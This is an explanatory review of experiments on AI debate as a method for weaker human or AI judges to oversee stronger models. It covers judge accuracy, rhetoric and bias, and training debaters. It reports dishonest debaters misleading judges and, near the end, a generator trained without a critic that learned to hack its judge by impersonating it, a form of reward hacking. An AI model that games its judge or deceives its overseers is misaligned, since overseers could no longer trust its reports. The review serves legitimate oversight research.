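P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

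Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. The researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1 without optimisation at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an average rating of 141 across several AI judges. The formula predicts that it would win about 69% of debates against the unoptimised Claude 2.1.

These ratings measure how persuasive a debater is, regardless of whether its answer is correct. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and wrong answers. They used these to measure the truth advantage, which is how much more often a debater wins when assigned the correct answer than when assigned the wrong one. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the difference grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

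When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge is right exactly when the copy with the correct answer wins. The formula converts the difference between a debater's two ratings into judge accuracy. A difference of 100 points gives 64%, and one of 200 points gives 76%. Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by having debaters argue against copies of themselves on 400 new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The trend also held with two weaker models as judges.

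With consultants, accuracy fell instead, because choosing the most persuasive of many arguments helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues thought ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending false ones, so arguments for false answers had more room to improve. In debate, each model's opponent improved at the same time.

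Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the lead author of the 2023 study, identified a weakness in this comparison. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it does so whether the consultant is right or wrong, its accuracy is

(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 50%

A judge this trusting is bound to do badly in consultancy, so we can infer little from its results about more sceptical judges. Human judges reached 78% accuracy with consultants from the same model. Debate doesn't depend on such trust, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that skill still helped in debate when the judge was better calibrated.

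The evidence that more skilled debaters help human judges is weaker. In a separate trial, people were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models than between GPT-4-Turbo debaters, but the questions were different. Human accuracy was very similar with Claude 2.1 using best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 using best-of-16, even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. A debater's ability to persuade AI judges therefore may not reliably predict its effect on people.

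### Missing information and missing ability

The hidden-story experiments test whether an opponent can find a flaw in an argument and show it to the judge, but in a favourable case. The flawed argument often contradicts a particular sentence in the story, and once the honest debater quotes that sentence, the judge can understand it as well as anyone.

A gap in ability may be harder to close than a gap in access to evidence. A judge might have the complete stress calculation for a bridge but be unable to follow the mathematics. If a debater quotes the decisive line, the judge still won't know whether it is right. The judge needs an explanation, and has to tell a correct one from a false one that seems equally convincing.

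Khan and colleagues had tried removing the information gap. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten sets of questions. Debate also didn't help when GPT-4 argued both sides and a weaker model, Claude 2, judged. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge couldn't weigh the arguments well enough, and that a judge who knows the subject can ignore the debate. On very hard science questions, the debaters knew too little to argue well. None of the models in these trials had been specially trained to debate. The next section covers experiments with human judges who lack expertise rather than information.

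The researchers had good reasons to hide the text. They needed questions with known answers, so Michael described the practical goal as raising a non-expert to the level of an expert. Stories make this easy to repeat, because the judge starts each new story knowing nothing about it. Michael and colleagues also argued that a judge who depends entirely on the debaters is more like someone overseeing a system that knows far more than any person. The average human debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges weren't reading the text for themselves.

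Khan and colleagues also chose long stories because AI debaters can find material in them to support a false answer. On questions about mathematics or general knowledge, models assigned to defend the wrong answer often gave up or admitted their mistakes, which would make the judge look accurate without testing the judge.

For these reasons, the stories are a fair test of whether competition brings out hidden evidence. But following an expert's reasoning is different from understanding a sentence, and Michael and colleagues said it wasn't clear that their result would extend to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

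### Relying on verified quotations

The quotations give the judge something to trust when both debaters may be lying. To test how much this matters, Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge the quotations alone, the arguments alone, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. The debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side even when the judge also had verified quotations. The researchers kept both quotations and arguments because that seemed closer to how people would use debate.

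If quotations weren't verified, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell. Even verified quotations can't directly prove that something is absent. In the alien ship example, a judge without the story can't search it for bounty hunters. The judge can only infer that the story probably doesn't mention them, because the debater arguing for them never quotes a line that does.

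Khan and colleagues expected other subjects to have their own forms of evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. A debate about whether a policy would be fair has no obvious equivalent. Michael and colleagues raised the related problem that a debater might have knowledge learned from many examples, such as an expert's trained intuition, but be unable to support it with a few short extracts. Even in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, 26% of the failed debates involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

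According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) objected that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how fully such experiments can test the benefits that theory predicts. The theory concerns problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, but a reader with an hour could answer most of these questions without a debate.

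### Debaters short of optimal play

None of the debaters in these experiments was superhuman. The human debaters were skilled amateurs, and the models often made basic mistakes. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. A stronger model would probably choose better ones, which is a reason to expect judges' accuracy to rise.

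The dishonest side may have had even more room to improve. Companies had trained these models to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer, despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues adjusted their prompts to make such concessions less common, and warned that they can inflate accuracy. They didn't know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Best-of-N can't answer this question, because it only selects from arguments the model already tends to write and so misses any trick the model never tries.

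Michael and colleagues found little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem for Barnes and Christiano. But their questions depended on short passages of text, while Barnes and Christiano's physics questions needed long chains of reasoning in which a flaw could be hard to find. They also acknowledged that a dishonest strategy their debaters hadn't found might defeat debate, or that the debaters might have given up too soon. Reading the transcripts couldn't rule this out, because the researchers would have had to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would fall for it. They thought a proper test might need AI debaters trained hard enough to discover such strategies themselves.

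## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and susceptibility to rhetoric

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about a story before they heard it discussed. But people do have opinions on topics such as vaccines or the reliability of an AI system, and these opinions could lead a judge to accept weak arguments for a familiar answer. A debater's style could also sway the verdict. Four studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested these influences on human judges.

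### Opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, and experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks. A judge who believes that masks work in general might still get this wrong.

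GPT-4o played both debaters in debate and the single adviser in consultancy. Each format had 448 sessions of three rounds. The AI could cite reference sources, and the judge could ask questions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

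Judges ended about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where they hear from a single adviser (p < 0.01). Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges, but only because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was under five points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

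A single adviser (a setup called consultancy) did the most harm by talking judges out of correct answers. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Debate protected these judges better, with mainstream judges switching from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

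Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. Among those who were initially more than 70% confident, 33% switched to the right answer after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that chance could explain. Most of these judges therefore kept their false belief, even after hearing an AI system argue for the truth.

Judges also gave more realistic confidence ratings after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

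(c − y)²

where c is the judge's confidence and y is 1 if the judge is right and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They were overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

The experiment was a fairly mild test of bias. Mainstream and sceptical judges started with almost the same accuracy, so their general opinions can't have had much effect on their answers to these particular claims. The debaters also relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. Rahman and colleagues ran further trials with AI judges, including some on climate claims. AI judges did best when the researchers gave them the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs and told the debaters about these. With this setup, they reached 78.5%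 accuracy on the COVID-19 claims after debate.

### Trust in the system being checked

A judge may also start out believing that the AI system is usually right. This belief doesn't help in an ordinary consultancy experiment, because the researchers make the system argue for the wrong answer half the time. Trusting the system would often be sensible in open consultancy, where it chooses its own answer, as it would in everyday use.

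In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could catch GPT-4's mistakes. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of the artificial language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, but knew only that the model was right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

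Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Each participant spent around 16 hours on research, but they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but a judge who weighs evidence correctly should still lose confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, while finding a contradiction divides them by four. For wrong answers, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

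0.8 × ln(1.19) + 0.2 × ln(0.25) ≈ −0.14

The participants' average log odds rose instead, perhaps because they missed contradictions or gave too much weight to not finding any. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the material online may have been misleading for some of those. The research still helped somewhat, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

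The list may have failed partly because its points were poor. Experts reviewed the points GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 questions it got wrong, and thought only 39% of those points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants had exchanged more messages with the model when they ended up wrong than when they ended up right, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. With a model that is right 75% of the time, someone who knows 20% of the answers would score

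0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

This score is higher than both the person's and the model's, although the person never catches the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to 75% and the person misses all of the model's errors.

These results don't show that debate would fail in the same situation, because Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds. In a preliminary trial with 192 people, they showed some participants one AI-written argument for each answer. The model they used, GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time on its own, compared with 69% for people who could question it and 73% for those who also read the two arguments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model that was free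 to choose its own answer.

### Changing false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, used beliefs that pointed directly to a wrong answer. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In each group, about half the participants held a false general belief about their subject. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with early research, when it restricted an existing market.

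The study had 507 participants, each of whom took part in a single debate or consultancy. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. The participants chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate. The debaters probably knew more about the subject than the participants did, but unlike in the story experiments, they had no hidden text to give them an advantage.

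In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, although participants became more confident.

The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. This was partly by design, because half the participants held a belief that favoured the false statement. Even if everyone else had chosen correctly, the group would have started at only about 50%. The rest of the shortfall may be luck, since the other four groups started between 50% and 52%.

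The final accuracy is modest. The percentages match 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and if all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. If judges had abandoned their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would also be expected to rise from 41% to 50%. Chance could also explain the final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy.

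Combining this group with two others that answered the same question before and after a debate gives stronger evidence. Across the three groups, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably helped, but judges still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

Keeping only the confident verdicts raised accuracy. In a pool of debate participants, accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those given with at least 75% confidence, and 75.0% for those given with at least 85% confidence. The 85% threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Confident verdicts were wrong much less often in the story debates of Khan and colleagues.

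Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges had corrected their general belief or only their answer to the debated question. After the debate about US policy, for example, they asked a separate group whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight (the true answer) or a test flight (the false one). Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one. The researchers thought this suggested that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% was almost the same as the final accuracy in the main debate group. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction.

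The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them. The questions were about facts, so a good result on them may not carry over to problems that need long chains of reasoning.

### Votes and panels

Combining several judges' verdicts gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' answers and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. They also weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge with a rating of 90 would outvote two with ratings of 40 and 45. With this weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

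The final results were correct for 45 of 72 groups without weighting and 47 with it, so there is little reason to prefer one method over the other. The trials didn't test whether voting protects against judge hacking, because the debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't look for one that would fool most of the jury. Group discussion didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

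Discussion had larger effects on AI judges. In separate trials, the researchers instructed AI models to hold either a true or a false general belief, then formed panels of three or seven in which holders of one belief outnumbered the others by one. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed models from several companies. After reading the debate, the panel members discussed it and could change their answers.

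| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, even though those with right answers had started out more confident. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer, though the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the accuracy of the panels of seven copies. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from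 49.0% to 44.0%.

Carro and colleagues suggested that the false views may have been more persuasive, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alternatively, the models may have been less likely to abandon the false beliefs they had been instructed to adopt. The members of mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The loss of accuracy occurred when AI judges talked to each other, and the human groups showed no similar loss.

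### Rhetoric in detective stories

The most direct test of rhetoric is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), which used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use every fact in the story. The judges, who hadn't read the story, saw each side describe the scene, make its case and answer its opponent.

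The researchers had an AI model write one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring gives a favourable point early, so that it colours how the judge sees later evidence.
- Verbosity makes the case longer.
- Fallacies replace sound reasoning with errors such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon uses professional-sounding language to make a case seem more expert.

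The side accusing the culprit used each technique in some debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If two sides would otherwise win equally often, the side using the rhetoric would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study can't show which of them worked.

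The average effect may also be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues pre-selected the dialogues. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if the rhetoric changed at least one judge's verdict in its favour and none the other way. They rewrote the dialogues that failed. But training would also select arguments that work on judges, and could select them much more thoroughly.

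A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the rhetoric. When the researchers rewrote one side's turns, they left the other side's unchanged. If a debater introduced a false dilemma, its opponent still replied to the original argument and never pointed out the mistake. The study shows that people are susceptible to these techniques in a two-sided transcript, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

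### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). Overall accuracy was only about 52% if the two orders were equally common. Liu and colleagues made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story were most inclined to blame.

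The experiment can't fully separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. If the first two were easier to solve, judges would have done better on them whoever spoke first. To settle this, the researchers would need to run each story in both orders.

If the effect is real, it is a serious problem by Kovařík and Carey's proposed standard that changing the order of speakers shouldn't greatly change who wins. Many debate experiments try to avoid the problem. In the study by Carro and colleagues, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing the other's, and the researchers prepared every debate in two versions with the arguments in opposite orders, so neither side benefits from the order on average. Each judge still reads one argument first, and might have given a different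 verdict had the order been reversed.

### Can an honest debater use the same rhetoric?

Debate can raise average accuracy even if judges respond to things unrelated to the truth. For example, suppose an honest debater wins 60% of debates in plain language, and rhetoric adds nine percentage points to the chances of whoever uses it.

| Who uses the rhetoric | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
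| Only the honest debater | 69% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 51% |
| Both sides | 60% |

If each side is equally likely to be the only one using rhetoric, the honest debater wins 60% of the time on average, the same as if the judges had ignored rhetoric completely. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't reveal whether rhetoric swayed them. It may also hide the effect of rhetoric in the experiments by Rahman and Carro, in which the same model argued both sides and probably used a similar style for each. Their accuracy figures can't show how the judges would have responded if only one side had used strong rhetoric.

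The last row of the table gives some reason for optimism. If training rewards rhetoric, both debaters should learn it, and the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their dialogues had rhetoric on both sides. They also reported only a single overall effect, so they did not establish whether rhetoric helps an honest debater as much as a dishonest one.

Rhetorical tactics may not cancel out when both debaters use them. Jargon can hide a weak step, which helps a debater whose case has one, but an honest debater usually wants the judge to see the step clearly. If both sides use jargon, the judge may understand neither and guess, and the honest debater would then win 50% of debates instead of 60%. Fallacies are also less useful to an honest debater, because they give the opponent a real mistake to attack. Any effect of speaking first can't cancel out within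 a debate, because only one debater can do it.

Even where the effects cancel, the winning answers would be longer, full of jargon and harder for people to check. A debater trained this way would also learn techniques that could mislead someone who hears no opposing argument.

Pointing out an opponent's rhetoric might help an honest debater. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used rhetoric, and those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). People may discount rhetoric once they notice it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

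Drawing the judge's attention to the evidence might also help. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the others. Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to focus on physical evidence, so those who did may have been better judges or may have read stories with unusually clear physical evidence. The researchers suggested testing checklists that ask judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide.

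Some advantages are easier to remove by changing the rules. A word limit restricts verbosity, and showing the debate to different judges in opposite orders shows whether the order affected the result. If the two sets of judges disagree, the developers could leave the question unresolved instead of rewarding whichever debater spoke first.

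## Whether judges stay accurate as debaters grow more persuasive

When Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive, their AI judges became more accurate. If the same happens with much stronger debaters and other kinds of questions, debate will become more reliable as AI systems improve. For that to happen, the debater arguing for the true answer must keep or increase its advantage as both debaters get better at winning.

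A debater's overall Elo rating can't show whether it does. In an invented example, training raises a debater's average rating from 100 to 300. Judge accuracy when the debater faces a copy of itself depends on how the gain is divided:

| Debater | Rating with the correct answer | Rating with the wrong answer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| After training, truth advantage grows | 400 | 200 | 76% |
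| After training, truth advantage holds | 350 | 250 | 64% |
| After training, truth advantage shrinks | 320 | 280 | 56% |

In some experiments, the model writes its own answer instead of defending an assigned one. Researchers can then also measure answer accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Answer accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions.

### AI judges and human judges

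Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with AI judges. These experiments can show whether opposing arguments help a judge that makes mistakes and whether debaters learn to find those mistakes through training, but not which mistakes people would make.

The judge and the debaters are also often closely related models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study from Google DeepMind, they had similar designs and training data. The study warns that the gap between a person and a superhuman system could cause different kinds of failure.

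Still, AI judges may do most of the judging in practice. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for people to read during training. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team expects current models to judge the next generation while people design the rules and audit the results. Experiments with AI judges are directly relevant to that arrangement, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the judge.

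### Comparing existing models

The easiest way to vary debaters' skill is to use existing models of different strengths. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this with nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judges could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, debaters and judges had the same information, so the debaters' only possible advantage was ability.

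Before varying the debaters, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides in front of four different judges. With an information gap, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone. On the text-only questions without a gap, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
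| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The weakest judge may not have been able to follow the arguments, and the strongest had little to learn from debaters no more capable than itself.

Kenton and colleagues then compared five debaters of different strengths, each limited to one opening argument. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. With an information gap, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy rose. Without a gap, neither showed a clear trend.

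The flat result is weak evidence, because the debaters differed less in persuasiveness without an information gap. The main judge was also as capable as the strongest debater, although a weaker judge gave broadly similar results. A separate replication on grade-school mathematics, with seven debating models and four judges, also found that more persuasive debaters did not tend to produce more accurate verdicts.

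Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the judges as well as the debaters. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges. More capable debaters, however, were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer, so a given judge was right about as often with strong debaters as with weak ones. This suggests that the truth advantage held steady, but with only 20 questions in each set, the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

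Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI system were rated 400 points above its overseer, a gap at which people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other oversight games, such as finding a flaw that another model had planted in a program.

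Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At a rating gap of 400 points, the estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance. That estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models' ratings spanned only 274 points. In the calculation, success generally fell as the gap widened, and debate settled near 50%. A wider gap can also mean a weaker judge, so accuracy can fall even if stronger debaters are no more deceptive.

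### Arguing for what a model believes

The advantage of arguing for the truth could come partly from debaters arguing better for what they already believe. As models become more knowledgeable, their beliefs are more often correct, so this effect would usually favor the right answer, except on questions where a strong model is mistaken.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

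However, the judge's own opinions may explain some of this. The judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, about 85% of the time in debates. If the debaters and judge had learned similar opinions, a debater defending its own belief would often be arguing for something the judge already believed. In a separate comparison of individual arguments, another AI model rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The questions also had no answer key, so the experiment couldn't measure judge accuracy.

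Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when a strong model is mistaken. They looked at debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself, while a copy defended the other answer. Judges rejected the first debater's wrong answers much more often than in consultancy, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject its correct ones. An opponent can therefore expose a mistaken belief even when it shares that belief.

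### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic from the same model decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

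The team later added mathematics problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give these changes in judge accuracy when a critic took part:

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 points |
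| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 points, not significant |

In the original five pairings, on programming and logic, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In those three pairings, the judges also did some checking of their own in at least 91% of the full debates where they reached a correct verdict. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the figures were 31% and 53%, and the judges often just summarised what the critic had said. Those two pairings lacked both a critic who was better than the judge and a judge who regularly checked claims,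 so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough without the other.

The mathematics results are weaker than they look in the table. On the study's main measure, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 when the proposer also defended the solution without a critic, and 0.746 with a full debate. The critic mostly undid the harm caused by the proposer's extra arguments.

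The follow-up also found that, in the three model pairings it examined, judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues thought judges were probably just accepting the critic's opinion in many cases. But the questions that misled the critic may also have been harder for everyone, which would produce a similar pattern.

If judges mostly copy the critic, a more capable critic will make them more accurate as long as it gives its honest opinion. The critics in this experiment were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. A commenter on the follow-up thought this setup was closer to helping a grader than to adversarial debate. A critic rewarded for defeating every solution would have a reason to mislead a judge who trusted it.

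### Training debaters to win

Training tests the truth advantage more directly, because it can teach debaters arguments they would not otherwise make. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 study by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, was the first to report that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The debates used the hidden stories from earlier experiments, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, played both debaters. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and its reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that answer at the end of the debate, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

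The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from earlier debate and consultancy experiments. Before this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though half the consultants defended wrong answers. The training made it more accurate and better calibrated. It is the closest to a human judge in any of the training studies, although it learned from verdicts on debaters that had not been trained like the ones in this study.

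Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during debate training, far more than chance would explain. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. In another test, the judge saw two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer, and neither consultant could see or answer the other. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. But judge accuracy didn't rise as these consultants became more persuasive.

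The debaters in this study (Llama 3 8B) knew more than the judge (GPT-4-Turbo) but were much less capable. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debaters better at revealing hidden evidence, but it doesn't test whether a judge can judge accurately when the debaters reason better than it does.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* put the judge at a disadvantage in ability. The debaters were a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Training on each problem worked as follows:

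1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A critic argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

The same model learned both roles. In the comparison runs there was no critic, so the generator had only to satisfy the judge.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising, but its answers improved at first and then got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained text impersonating another participant, such as the judge. The judge's written reasoning shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

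The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well its verdicts match the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, the generator writes 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones.

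| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC | Generator's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge hacking | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| After judge hacking | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The generator's reward is much higher, although its solutions are no better. Judge accuracy falls by only 11 points because most solutions are still correct, but the MCC falls by more than half.

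In the experiment, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily without a critic and took much longer to decline with one. Answer accuracy rose to a higher peak with debate and stayed near it.

| Source of the reward | Highest answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but notes that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

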